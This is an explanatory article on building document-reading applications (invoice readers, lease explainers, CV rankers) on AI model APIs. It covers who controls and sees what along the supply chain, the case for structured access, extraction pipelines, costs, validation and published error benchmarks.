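# Broad Access to AI Model APIs and Its Effects on Oversight, Responsibility and Concentration

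## What is a model API, and who is involved when an application is built on one?

An application programming interface (API) is a way for one program to call another. A model API lets a program send text or files to an AI model on someone else's machines and get the model's output back, usually for a fee that depends on the amount of text. Large AI models are expensive to train and need specialised hardware to run, but a developer who uses a model API does not pay directly for the training or the hardware. So one programmer with an account can build software that reads contracts or sorts complaints.

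Commercial APIs for general-purpose language models date from June 2020, when the AI company OpenAI opened a private test of one. Most AI systems at the time did a single job, but customers could try OpenAI's "text in, text out" interface on almost any task in English (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI hoped the API would "greatly lower the barrier" to building useful products, and said in the same announcement that it would cut off customers whose uses were obviously harmful. Most disputes about model APIs concern how compatible this easy access is with the provider's power to withdraw it.

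For example, one developer could build three applications this way. An invoice reader extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the due date from a supplier's bill. A lease explainer answers a tenant's questions about an uploaded lease, such as whether the landlord may keep the deposit. A CV ranker compares job applications with a job description and gives the recruiter an ordered list.

The three applications are similar as software, but their mistakes have different consequences. A wrong invoice total costs money, but a clerk can catch it by looking at the invoice, and the supplier will complain if nobody does. A tenant who uploads a lease because she cannot follow it will struggle to spot a wrong answer, and she may give up a right because of it. With the CV ranker, the person harmed by a mistake never uses the software and may not know it exists. The European Union's AI Act classes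 recruitment software as high-risk, and Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, treat a CV-screening tool built on another company's model as the hardest case for a developer trying to comply.

### What happens in a single request

When the tenant asks about her deposit, the lease explainer's program sends a request over the internet. *PDF support*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example of such a request in about twenty lines of code. The request contains a secret key that identifies the customer's account, the name of a model, a limit on the length of the answer, the web address of a PDF and a one-sentence question.

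In most applications, the developer also writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, which the program attaches to every question without showing them to the user. For the tenant's lease explainer, they might tell the model to answer only from the lease, quote the relevant clause and decline questions about anything else. The model receives these instructions as text alongside the lease and the question, so they influence its output but do not guarantee that it will comply.

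Anthropic's system converts each page of the PDF into an image and also extracts its text. The model receives both, so it can work with tables and floor plans as well as sentences. One request can include up to 600 pages, or 100 for models that can handle less text at once.

Before the model processes any text, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. Anthropic estimates that a page of a PDF typically yields 1,500 to 3,000 tokens of text, plus more for the page image. The model then generates its answer, also in tokens, and the provider's computers return it with counts of the input and output tokens, which determine the bill. Some models also produce intermediate reasoning that isn't part of the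 answer but that the customer pays for as output, so a short answer can cost more than its length suggests.

Answering the tenant's question would cost little. OpenAI's *Changelog* for autumn 2026 lists GPT-6.1 Sol, a model for complex professional work, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. A twenty-page lease at 3,000 tokens a page is 60,000 tokens, and a 750-word answer is about 1,000. The question would therefore cost about 13 cents with Sol and about two-thirds of a cent with Luna. These figures are rough because they apply Anthropic's page estimate to OpenAI's prices and leave out page images and hidden reasoning. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would deter very few people from building a lease explainer.

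The request contains the lease, the instructions and the question, but no information about what the tenant does next, such as whether she checks the answer with a lawyer or moves out the following week.

### Who controls what, and who sees what

Researchers often describe the organisations behind an AI product as a supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines one organisation as upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's work with AI. The organisation that receives those inputs is downstream. Chip makers are far upstream, and the users of finished products are far downstream. For an application built on a model API, the most important part of the chain starts with the model provider.

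The **model provider** trains or hosts the model and sells access to it. It decides how the model behaves by default, what access costs, which uses it allows and who keeps an account. It can also read much of what passes through the API. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these may include customers' prompts and the model's answers. Since March 2023 it has not trained its models on data sent through the API unless the customer opts in. It approves some customers for zero data retention, which keeps their content out of those logs.

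Individual users are harder for the provider to distinguish, because every tenant's request to the lease explainer comes through the developer's one account. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* therefore encourages developers to attach to each request a code made by scrambling the user's name or email address. The provider can then tell one user from another without learning who they are.

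Often another company, a **cloud host**, stands between provider and developer and runs the model on its own computers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, does this through a service named Bedrock. It keeps the models in accounts that their makers cannot enter, so the makers cannot see customers' prompts or the answers. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic allows access to three of its models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, only if human review is possible. AWS stores the prompts and answers for up to 30 days and its staff may review them, but Anthropic does not receive them.

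An **intermediary** passes its users' requests directly to other companies' models. OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many models through one service, does not store prompts or answers by default, though it records details such as token counts and response times. Exceptions include suspected child sexual abuse material and requests to certain models, which OpenRouter or the provider may keep to prevent abuse. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require prior approval for a business that gives others direct access to OpenAI's models, but not for a product merely because it uses a model to power its features.

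The **application developer** builds the product. The developer of the lease explainer picks the model, writes the standing instructions, decides how long to keep uploaded leases and chooses whether the relevant clause appears beside each answer. This developer can see every upload and every reply but cannot look inside the model. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a developer who must explain each prediction but cannot probe the upstream model as it could its own. The developer has to rely on explanations from the upstream companies, which become less reliable as they are layered on one another. A rejected applicant who asks the CV ranker's developer for a reason may get a fluent paragraph that the developer has no good way to verify.

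The **deployer** is the organisation that uses the finished application, such as the employer that buys the CV ranker. It decides which vacancies to use the tool for, and whether a recruiter reads the applications at the bottom of the list. It may add its own instructions, for instance to favour local experience. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in such a chain can see only the instructions it contributed, although all of them together shape the output. An employer's instructions could therefore conflict with others it has never read.

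Punzi and colleagues, who developed their analysis with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, describe how little a recruiter can see of a typical screening tool's work. The tool extracts facts from each CV, converts them into lists of numbers, scores the match with the job description and draws up a shortlist before a human decides. If the first step drops a qualification because the CV has an unusual layout, the recruiter sees a low-ranked candidate but not the reason for the ranking. Punzi and colleagues trace the same lack of information down the chain. The developer struggles to get technical evidence from the model provider, so the employer struggles to oversee the tool, and the applicants bear the consequences.

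The **end user** is the person who uses the application, here the accounts clerk, the recruiter or the tenant. The lease explainer may have no deployer, since the tenant can use it on her own. An **affected person** is someone the application gives advice about or helps make a decision about. The job applicant controls little beyond the wording of a CV and may see only a rejection.

Real arrangements are more complicated than this list. One company can fill several roles, as OpenAI does by training models, selling access to them and running its own chatbot. Access can also pass through several companies. Cen and colleagues report, for example, that ByteDance reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. They prefer to call the arrangement a network. Even so, the companies with the most control over a model are usually far from the people its mistakes hurt. Those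 people know most about the harm but have almost no control over the model.

### Three ways to release a model

A company that has trained a model can keep it for internal use, sell access through an API, or publish the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's output. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models whose weights and other essential components, such as code and training data, are all public under terms that let people use and change them freely. Companies can also choose options in between, such as releasing a model to a few approved groups first.

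The choice between API-only access and downloadable weights matters most after release. A company that offers its model only through an API can still change the safety filters, monitor how customers use the model, close accounts or shut the service down, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can alter the model, host it themselves and pass it on, and its maker cannot recall it.

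The three options cannot be ranked simply by how many people each one reaches, because releasing a model does not by itself give people practical access to it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) explains that practical access also takes computing power, technical skill and a model that suits the task. The developer of a lease explainer has little use for a model file that needs a rack of expensive chips to run. OpenAI made much the same point in 2020, when it gave three reasons for choosing an API over open release: the revenue would pay for research, smaller businesses could not afford to run such large models themselves, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse. Many developers now reach open-weight models through an API as well, from a company that hosts them.

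### The case for structured access

Toby Shevlane made the fullest early argument for the API as a safety measure in *Structured Access* (2022), written at the University of Oxford. Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled service instead of releasing the model itself. Shevlane starts from the observation that a model is both a file, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which they can use. Publishing the file gives people both, while an API gives them only the tool.

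Shevlane argues that developers cannot easily publish a model file and hold back only the dangerous part, because harmful and harmless know-how are hard to separate. Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive replies, released the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could not run the chatbot at all unless they found a substitute for the missing code, and those who found one had the full chatbot, including its offensive replies. Publishing also makes it harder to limit how information is used, because the publisher cannot take it back and recipients can share it with people the publisher would have refused.

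Shevlane argues that structured access must restrict how a model is used and keep users from getting around those restrictions. Some limits belong in the model's training and others in the procedure for getting access. A company that does not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or it could turn away customers who want a diagnostic tool, which would keep the model useful for everything else. Neither limit lasts if users can retrain the model to remove it or build a copy without it. API customers never receive the model file, so they can't do either in the simplest ways. They can still try to train an imitation on the model's answers, so Shevlane suggests limiting the number of requests.

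The remaining advantage is time to correct mistakes. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* invokes the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time a technology's effects are clear, nobody can reverse them. If a company runs its model behind an API and later finds that it misjudged a use, it can stop that use.

How much that is worth depends on what the provider can observe. Shevlane gives the example of a chatbot for mathematics questions. Its developer puts sample exchanges into every request, including one in which the chatbot declines a question about an election, and the provider can check the requests to see whether the chatbot has become something broader. That works because the change shows up in the text. The CV ranker's requests, however, look the same whether the recruiter reads every application or discards all but the top five, a difference that matters enormously to the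 applicants. Zero data retention and cloud hosting further limit what the provider can see, and providers agree to both for sound commercial and privacy reasons.

Shevlane raises the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies, which have a commercial interest in their decisions about access and may answer to nobody for them. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules and leave companies to apply them, as shops apply the law on selling alcohol to minors. He also doubts that open release would spread power in the way its supporters expect. Someone who downloads a model can use it freely but has no say over how others use it, and people who are already powerful often gain the most from a new tool. For example, he notes that an employee cannot use the company's surveillance software to monitor the boss.

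The point about freedom and power is a good one, but it understates the value of freedom. Unlike a developer who has downloaded a model, one who depends on an API needs someone else's permission to keep an application running. The weakness of the reply about outside rules is that it describes institutions someone would have to build, and an API works without them. When Shevlane wrote, OpenAI decided for itself which applications to permit. Four years later, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still describes structured access and staged release as choices a model developer makes about its own interface, and proposes that regulators administer the levels of access instead.

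One person can build the lease explainer because a large company runs the model for everybody. That arrangement also makes the explainer precarious, because the company can change the price, the rules or the model without asking the developer or the tenants.

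## How does one developer build an application that reads documents?

Software that reads invoices existed before general-purpose AI models, and building it used to take a team. *OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company SAP and Stanford University, describes a two-stage method that most mature industrial systems still use. Optical character recognition (OCR) first turns a picture of a page into text. A second, specialised model then sorts the text into named fields such as supplier and total. Mistakes in the first stage carry over into the second, and each new kind of document takes a lot of new work.

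The crudest method for the second stage is a rule about position, such as taking the total from a certain box near the bottom of the page. Mindee's *The architect’s guide to LLM document processing*, from a company that sells document-reading software, makes the common complaint that the rule fails when a supplier moves the total two centimetres to the left. A trained model handles variation better, but it needs examples that people have labelled. Code for America's *How We Built Our AI Application to Handle PDFs* describes a project in which an expert supplied thousands of documents labelled only by type. Marking the supplier, date and total on every page takes longer, and a model trained on the result is of little use for leases.

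A general-purpose model removes most of this labelling. The developer describes in words which fields to extract, and the same model can process a German invoice and an English lease. The developer still has to write the software around the model, which involves most of the decisions that determine how good the application is.

### Getting the pages into the model

The invoice reader first has to accept whatever suppliers send, including PDFs, phone photographs, Word files and spreadsheets. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the model receives both the text and the page images of a PDF, but only the text of a Word document, so it doesn't receive a supplier's name that appears only in a logo. OpenAI advises developers to convert files with charts or diagrams to PDF first. From a spreadsheet, the API takes at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a summary, so an itemised phone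 bill with 1,400 rows arrives incomplete. Anthropic does not accept password-protected PDFs. Much of the first week's code is therefore dull work, such as converting files, turning sideways scans upright and splitting files that are too large.

Many PDFs already contain machine-readable text that the software can copy out. *Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads* (2026) reports on a system that did this for 92% of about 10,500 pages and ran a recognition model only on the rest. The whole process still took 2,670 to 3,410 seconds, depending on the recognition model, and about 2,060 of those seconds went to cleaning up images and analysing page layouts.

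For scans and photographs, the developer can use OCR software to produce text for the model or give the model the page image directly. Shen and colleagues compared the two methods on hand-annotated business documents from supply chains and finance. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of true values that the software found, and is 100 when both are perfect. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 76.8 from images alone, 74.1 from OCR text and 75.6 from both together. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus averaged 50.1 from images and 70.1 from OCR text. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the scores are out of date, but it is probably still true that OCR adds little accuracy once a model is good enough with images. The comparison also favored OCR, because SAP used an in-house engine that had beaten the commercial services in SAP's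 own tests.

OCR still has two advantages. One is cost. Anthropic divides an image into squares of 28 by 28 pixels and charges for each square as a token, so a page image of 1,000 by 1,400 pixels costs 36 × 50 = 1,800 tokens on top of any text. Anthropic's own example is a three-page PDF that uses about 1,000 tokens as text and about 7,000 with images. (Those must be short pages, given its usual estimate of at least 1,500 text tokens for each.)

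The other advantage is that OCR keeps evidence of where each word came from. *Operationalizing Document AI* (Fehlis, Bengfort and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the AI consultancy Kungfu.ai whose OCR step records each word's position and a confidence score. An accounts clerk can then click on a total and see where on the page it came from. Fehlis and colleagues chose OCR partly for this reason, and warn that word-level evidence is harder to preserve when a model works only from images.

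Images are better when the layout carries meaning, as with ticked boxes or tables with merged cells. Shen and colleagues found that models working from images misread more characters but made fewer mistakes about which field a value belonged to. A developer can also choose text or an image for each page. *EcoDoc* (2025) presents a system that does this based on the page and the question. On two standard tests, it cut costs by a factor of up to 10 and waiting time by a factor of up to 2.29, with no loss of accuracy. For a first version of the invoice reader, though, the simplest approach is to send each PDF as it is and let the provider supply both text and images, because more complex methods save little until the volume is large.

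### Sending a document whole or searching it

An invoice usually has one or two pages, so the application sends all of it to the model. For longer documents, the application can use retrieval instead. It splits the document into passages and indexes them. It then finds the passages that best match each question and sends only those to the model.

Building the index takes computation, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how many questions people ask. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) used a test set with about eight questions per document. An index that matches words took less than a second to build on an ordinary processor. A method that has a language model condense each page in advance needed an average of 43 model calls per document, or about 5.3 per question. If a tenant asks only one question about a lease, most of that preparation goes unused.

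The lease explainer should probably send the whole lease anyway. A clause on page 4 may let the landlord keep the deposit "subject to Schedule 2", and Schedule 2 may never use the word "deposit". A search can easily return the clause without the exception, and the answer would then look well supported but be wrong.

Caching makes this affordable because the provider keeps the processed document for a while and charges less when later requests reuse it. At the prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, storing a 60,000-token lease for thirty minutes with GPT-6.2 Sol, a mid-priced model, costs 15 cents. Each further question in that time costs 0.6 cents for the lease, plus the price of the answer.

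Retrieval makes sense when the material is too large or too expensive to send. A rate card that OpenAI publishes for some enterprise customers doubles the input price once a request passes 272,000 tokens, or about 90 dense pages. A landlord who wants to search 4,000 leases needs an index. OpenAI will also run the index for $2.50 per thousand searches, plus ten cents per gigabyte per day after the first gigabyte, which is free.

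### Turning the output into a record

An accounting program needs fields rather than sentences, so the developer writes a schema, which lists each field to fill and its type. For the invoice reader, the schema might include the supplier's name, the invoice number, two dates, a currency, the line items, the net amount, the tax and the total.

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains how the API enforces a schema through constrained decoding. As the model generates each token, the software rules out any that would break the required format. In Anthropic's example, an email from a man who wants a product demonstration becomes four fields: his name, his address, the plan he is interested in and a true-or-false value for whether he wants a demonstration. The result always has the required fields in the required types, so the developer no longer needs code to repair missing brackets or repeat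 failed requests.

The guarantee covers only the form of the output. tianpan.co's *Document AI in Production* (2026) warns that a model can invent a value, omit the last rows of a table or put a value in the wrong field, and the developer's program will still receive well-formed data and a success code. If the schema requires a due date and the invoice has none, the model has to put something there, so the schema should allow an explicit "not stated". Wording also matters. Shen and colleagues raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's average score from 76.8 to 78.9 by clarifying the field descriptions, tightening the format rules and adding prompts to reason.

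Each value should also come with a page number and the exact words that support it. Some APIs have a built-in citation feature, but AWS notes that requests to Anthropic's models fail if a developer combines it with a fixed schema, so the developer has to add the page and the quotation to the schema as ordinary fields. Amazon's Converse interface also passes a PDF's page images to Claude only when citations are switched on. A developer who sends PDFs that way has to choose between the images and the schema, or switch to another interface.

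The model can get a page number wrong just as it can get a total wrong, so the program should search the cited page for the quoted words. This check takes a few lines of code and catches many fabrications. It won't catch a subtotal that the model has labelled as the total, because those words are on the page. For scanned documents, the check needs OCR text to search, which is a reason to run OCR even if the model works from images.

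Ordinary code can then validate the record. The net amount plus tax should equal the total, and the line items should add up to the net amount. Both dates should be real dates, with the due date no earlier than the issue date. The supplier should be in the company's ledger, and the invoice number should not match one that the company has already paid. These checks do not depend on the model, so they can catch its errors. If it drops three rows from a table or misreads a digit, the sums will usually not match.

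A program can check much less of the output from the other two sample applications. It can confirm that a clause quoted by the lease explainer exists, but not that the explanation is right. It can look for impossible dates in the CV ranker's output, but it can't calculate whether the third candidate should have come first.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

A person reviews records that fail a check or that the software reads with low confidence. Fehlis and colleagues used the same idea to save money on sorting pages by type. A small classifier on their own computers sorted about 92% of pages correctly, while Claude sorted about 98% correctly but cost a cent a page. They sent a page to Claude only when the classifier's confidence fell below 0.7, which happened for 4% of pages, and they report 96% accuracy at a tenth of a cent per page.

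Those figures are barely consistent, because passing on 4% of pages can add four percentage points of accuracy only if the small classifier was wrong about nearly all of them. About 4% of all pages were still misclassified, and the classifier must have been confident about almost all of those. A review queue based on confidence scores would miss them, so the invoice reader's clerk should also get some records chosen at random.

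The developer also has to decide which kind of mistake the reviewer can best deal with. *MADP* (2026), which describes a document system with human review, compared four models. Mistral-Small-3.2 found 98.2% of the values it should have found, but only 89.8% of what it returned was correct. DeepSeek-OCR found 81.6% of the values, and 96.8% of what it returned was correct. The MADP team put Mistral's model into production, although it took 17.8 seconds per document, compared with 6 for DeepSeek-OCR. The opposite choice can make sense for invoices, because a clerk will notice an empty amount field, while a wrong amount may go straight through to payment.

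### What 50,000 pages cost

Suppose a company has 50,000 pages of invoices, and each page needs about 1,500 input tokens and 300 output tokens. The cost of the model is

cost = pages × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

where the token counts are per page and the prices are per token. The whole job uses 75 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model, one of the most capable on general sale, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10, and GPT-6 Luna $0.10 and $0.50.

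| Model | Input | Output | Total | Per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $600 | $600 | $1,200 | 2.4 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $150 | $150 | $300 | 0.6 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $7.50 | $7.50 | $15 | 0.03 cents |

Suppose a clerk checks 5% of the pages, spends two minutes on each and costs the company $30 an hour. Checking those 2,500 pages would take about 83 hours and cost $2,500. That is about twice the cost of the expensive model and more than 160 times the cost of the cheap one.

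The cheaper model may not be the better choice. Fable costs $1,185 more than Luna for the whole job, and each page the clerk checks costs a dollar. Fable therefore pays for itself if the clerk can check 1,185 fewer pages, or 2.6% of the total instead of 5%, without letting more errors through. The company can only find out whether that is true for these invoices by testing both models on them.

The value of the 5% check depends on how the company picks the pages. A random 5% sample will contain only about 5% of the errors. It gives a decent estimate of how often the application is wrong, but leaves nearly all the wrong records in the accounts. If the clerk reviews pages that failed a validation check, they will correct far more errors in the same 83 hours, but the company will learn much less about the overall error rate. A sensible company would split the clerk's time between random pages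 and pages that failed validation.

The model's bill could be higher than the table suggests. Adding a page image at 1,800 tokens would bring Fable's total to $1,920. Hidden reasoning could matter more, since 1,000 reasoning tokens per page would add $2,000 for Fable and $25 for Luna. The developer's instructions and schema also count as input each time the program sends them. For work that can wait, OpenAI takes 40% off eligible background requests with an eight-hour window on GPT-6 Luna and on GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the same list price as Fable. Prices have also been falling. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model at the time by 80%, according to its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026).

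Even with these adjustments, a small developer can use a cheap model to read 50,000 pages for less than the cost of one hour of the clerk's time. The expensive parts are checking the output and building an application people can rely on.

### What people have built

The system Fehlis and colleagues describe is a large one, handling thousands of multi-page documents an hour. It sorts the pages of scanned forms, runs OCR on each page, joins the text together and sends it to Claude Sonnet, a mid-range Anthropic model, in one request with a schema. OCR took about two-thirds of the time for a typical eight-page document, though the team had expected the language model to be the slow part. OCR handled the pages one at a time, taking one or two seconds for each, while Claude processed the text of all eight in about three seconds.

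That finding comes from runs on several hundred synthetic documents, and the team left detailed measurements for later. It also depends on the design, since an application that sends page images straight to a model has no OCR step. But it is consistent with the ingestion system above, where preparing the pages took longer than running the recognition model on them. Paying for a faster language model may therefore not speed up the slowest step.

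Fehlis and colleagues put the API cost of processing an eight-page document at about 3.8 cents, or roughly half a cent per page, with 3 cents of the total spent on the final extraction. This excludes the cost of servers, engineers and human review. Their introduction gives a much lower figure, a tenth of a cent per page at 96% accuracy, which the detailed results show is for sorting the pages.

The faults the team had to fix had little to do with AI. Documents wait in a queue, and if a worker program does not finish one in time, the queue gives it to another worker. The team first set the limit at 30 seconds. Documents typically took 15 to 25 seconds, but slower ones exceeded the limit, so the queue sent them out twice and produced duplicate results. In an invoice reader, a fault like that could lead a company to pay a supplier twice. Raising the limit to 300 seconds solved the problem. Code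 meant to detect stuck documents also started timing too early and marked documents as failed while they were still waiting to be processed.

A lone developer doesn't need most of this machinery. Fehlis and colleagues say that for small numbers of similar forms, a ready-made service or a single simple program may be cheaper to run. The warning applies once many people use the invoice reader.

Code for America, a non-profit that builds technology for public services, made a more modest tool and used a language model for only part of it. American state and local governments must make their web documents accessible to people with disabilities, and many have thousands of old PDFs. The tool gathers a government's PDFs in one place and suggests what to do with each, such as repairing it, converting it to a web page or removing it.

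The team trained XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning program, to sort the files into about a dozen types, such as forms and brochures. It was right 81% of the time without opening the files, using only information around each one, including its name, its web address and words near the link to it. That is accurate enough to help an official filter a list, though it would be a poor result for paying invoices. Sorting the files this way also avoids a paid request for every file.

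Code for America used a language model for the harder question of whether one of four legal exceptions applied to a document. It had no labelled examples for that question, and simple rules could not answer it. The team tests the model's answers by searching them for words that show certain facts are included, comparing its summaries with summaries written by people, and having a second language model grade the results. Code for America admits that a model acting as judge can add its own bias, so it does not rely on one method. It had an easier case than most developers because the documents were already public and an official makes the final decision.

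### How much coding models help

Language models can write the application as well as run inside it. *Building a Better Azure Document Intelligence Playground* (2025) is by Andrey Vykhodtsev, whose firm builds document-extraction software for Swiss insurers. He wanted a simple program to try Azure Document Intelligence, Microsoft's document-reading service, on different kinds of files. He gave the same instructions to three coding assistants and decided not to edit any code by hand.

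The developer built a working program with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in four to five hours. The model first wrote a 383-line specification and followed it. The program let a user upload a file, choose among more than twenty of Microsoft's document models and see the extracted fields marked on the page. His attempts with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 were still incomplete or inconsistent after several tries, so he gave up on them.

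Vykhodtsev built a test bench for colleagues and demonstrations, though he calls it production-ready. It relies on Microsoft's service to read the documents. He says security review, performance, checks against business rules and monitoring still need people, and he gives no figures for the accuracy of the extraction. Unlike someone new to the field, he knew exactly what to ask for, and his opening instruction specified the type of interface, the screen layout and how the program should connect to Microsoft's service.

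So the account is good evidence that a specialist can save days of work, but weaker evidence that a beginner can build a document application. The second claim is more plausible now, because the three coding models he used are several generations old and models improve quickly even from one version to the next. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, against 32.4% for Fable 5.1.

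A coding agent can now also do the extraction. It can write and run small programs until it has the fields from a difficult document, so the developer does not have to design a pipeline. *ExtractBench Pro* (2026) tested such agents alongside dedicated extraction services. The agent using GPT-6.1 Terra took 4.3 minutes per document on average and the one using Claude Opus 5.5 took 17.2, while eight dedicated services averaged between 3.2 and 8.6 minutes. Neither of those two agents had a run that failed or scored zero. Such times are far too long for an ordinary invoice but reasonable for the occasional 200-page contract that every other method fails on.

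Coding models have reduced the need to know how to program much more than the need to know what to check. A beginner can ask one for an invoice reader and get a program that works on the first ten invoices, but may not think to check how it handles a credit note, a document that reduces what the customer owes.

### What the API does not supply

The developer needs the right to collect documents, store them and send them to another company, and an account with a model provider does not grant that right. A supplier's invoice may contain bank details, a lease names the landlord as well as the tenant, and a CV consists of personal information. The choice of model can also affect what the developer may promise. Anthropic retains data sent to its Fable models for 30 days by default, so a lease explainer that tells tenants their files are deleted immediately would need a special arrangement or a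 different model.

The developer also has to make a test set of documents like the ones the application will receive, with the right answers filled in by people. Published scores are a poor substitute because a model's accuracy can vary widely between types of document. In the study by Shen and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro, working from images, scored 87.3 on supply-chain documents and 66.4 on financial ones.

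A small test set also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the invoice reader makes a mistake on 6 of 300 invoices, the measured error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. For the 50,000 pages above, at one invoice per page, that means about 500 to 2,000 wrong records. The developer needs to rerun the test after every change of model or instructions, which is a good reason to build the test set before the application.

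The developer is also responsible for security. The provider protects its own computers, but it can't stop a developer from leaving the secret key in a public web page, where anyone could copy it and run up a bill. It also can't prevent a flaw in the application that lets one tenant open another's lease by changing a number in a web address. A coding model may handle both correctly, but someone has to know enough to check. Documents from strangers add another risk because they can contain text written to manipulate the model.

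Knowledge of the subject is the hardest thing to obtain. A bookkeeper knows that a credit note should reduce the amount owed, and can quickly turn that into a validation rule. The lease explainer requires more specialized knowledge, because whether a landlord may keep a deposit often depends on local law as well as on the lease. A clause that the law overrides looks the same on the page as any other, so an application that quotes it accurately, with the right page number, can still wrongly tell the tenant that she has no claim. To prevent that, the developer needs a housing lawyer, or at least someone who has spent time advising tenants.

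## How do these applications fail, and who notices?

Even a carefully built document application that everyone uses honestly makes mistakes, and the most harmful ones tend to look like correct output. The clerk will report a crash in the invoice reader the same morning, but if the reader returns a believable total that is too high, the overpaid supplier may never complain.

### Misread pages and invented values

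The simplest failure is a misread or missing figure. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), a test of 58 models, gives several examples. GLM-OCR read a $426,370 total on a shipping document as $420,370, although it copied the same amount correctly where it was written out in words. HunyuanOCR left the $3,845 total out of a table of medical charges. Gemini 3.1 Pro read revenue growth of +11% as 112% on an unevenly lit page, but read it correctly in two other images of the same page.

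The researchers had language models generate the 1,475 test pages, so they knew what each one contained. They made three images of every page: a clean one, one with simulated damage such as bad lighting, and a real capture, such as a phone photo of a printout. The score, out of 100, measures how closely a model's output matches the text, tables and formulas on the page. On average, models scored 3.3 points lower with simulated damage than on clean images, and 11.6 points lower on real captures. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.0 on clean images and 75.3 on real captures. Formulas make up a third of the score and rarely appear on invoices, so a developer can't use the scores to estimate how many invoices a model would get wrong. The drop is more useful, because it suggests that a developer who tests the invoice reader on clean PDFs and then lets staff photograph their receipts should expect more errors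 than in testing.

Similarity scores also hardly change when one digit on a long page is wrong. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises errors by how badly they could mislead a reader. It covers 4,317 pages and six skills, including tables, charts and forms. For most skills, a page's score is the lower of how much content the software recovered and a cap that falls with each serious error. A single critical error, such as a wrong value on a form, is meant to lower the score by at least ten points, however long the page is. In one case, Mistral OCR 4.1 invented a table of percentages, and the new measure gave the output 58.7, whereas an older measure had given it 98.6, the same as a correct output.

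The best general-purpose model in the test, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 85.7 overall, 94.1 on tables but only 77.8 on forms. None of the ten highest-scoring systems reached 82 on forms. Doulcet and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, which sells document-reading software, and its product came first with 90.1. LlamaIndex staff also decided how serious each type of error was, so buyers have reason to wait for someone else to confirm the ranking. The weakness on forms is more believable because LlamaIndex's product has it too.

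*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), another LlamaIndex test, covers the next step, filling in a schema, using 370 business documents of 67 types. On crowded forms, the typical failure is inventing a value for a blank field. In a long report that mentions a figure several times, software may pick the wrong mention. With long lists, it may attach values to the wrong row or stop early. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those of more than fifty.

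Software that stops early can correctly read every value it reaches and still leave out half the rows. On an invoice, the remaining rows wouldn't add up to the total, but a list of a bankrupt company's creditors may have no total to check against. Spending more can solve much of this problem. An agent using GPT-5.5 scored 93.6% across the whole test, but it cost 27.8 cents a page, far too much for routine invoices.

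When a schema is very large, models can fail to produce a valid record at all. Ferguson, Pennington and Kiela (2026), in *ExtractBench*, a separate test with the same name, found that no model they tried could produce one for a financial schema with 369 fields. Those models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, are now several generations old. A program can at least detect and reject an invalid record, and the developer can split the schema into smaller requests.

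### Missed clauses and wrong passages

The lease explainer has to find the right clause before it can explain it. *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), the best-known early study of this problem, tested commercial legal research tools that search a legal database before answering. Magesh, Surani and colleagues, a team led from Stanford University, put about 200 questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The team counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, so an answer that linked to a genuine case could still be wrong.

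The Stanford team tested those tools in 2024, so its figures are out of date. Newer tests use better models and can show whether a wrong answer came from finding the wrong page or misreading the right one. For *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people wrote 15,000 questions about real PDFs and marked the pages that contained the evidence. The researchers then gave nine models the same 1,452 test questions and varied their access to each document.

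| Pages the model received | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 19.9% | 11.6% |
| The three pages a search returned | 74.9% | 72.5% | 51.7% |
| The whole document | 79.1% | 75.4% | 46.1% |
| Only the pages with the evidence | 81.7% | 80.2% | 70.5% |

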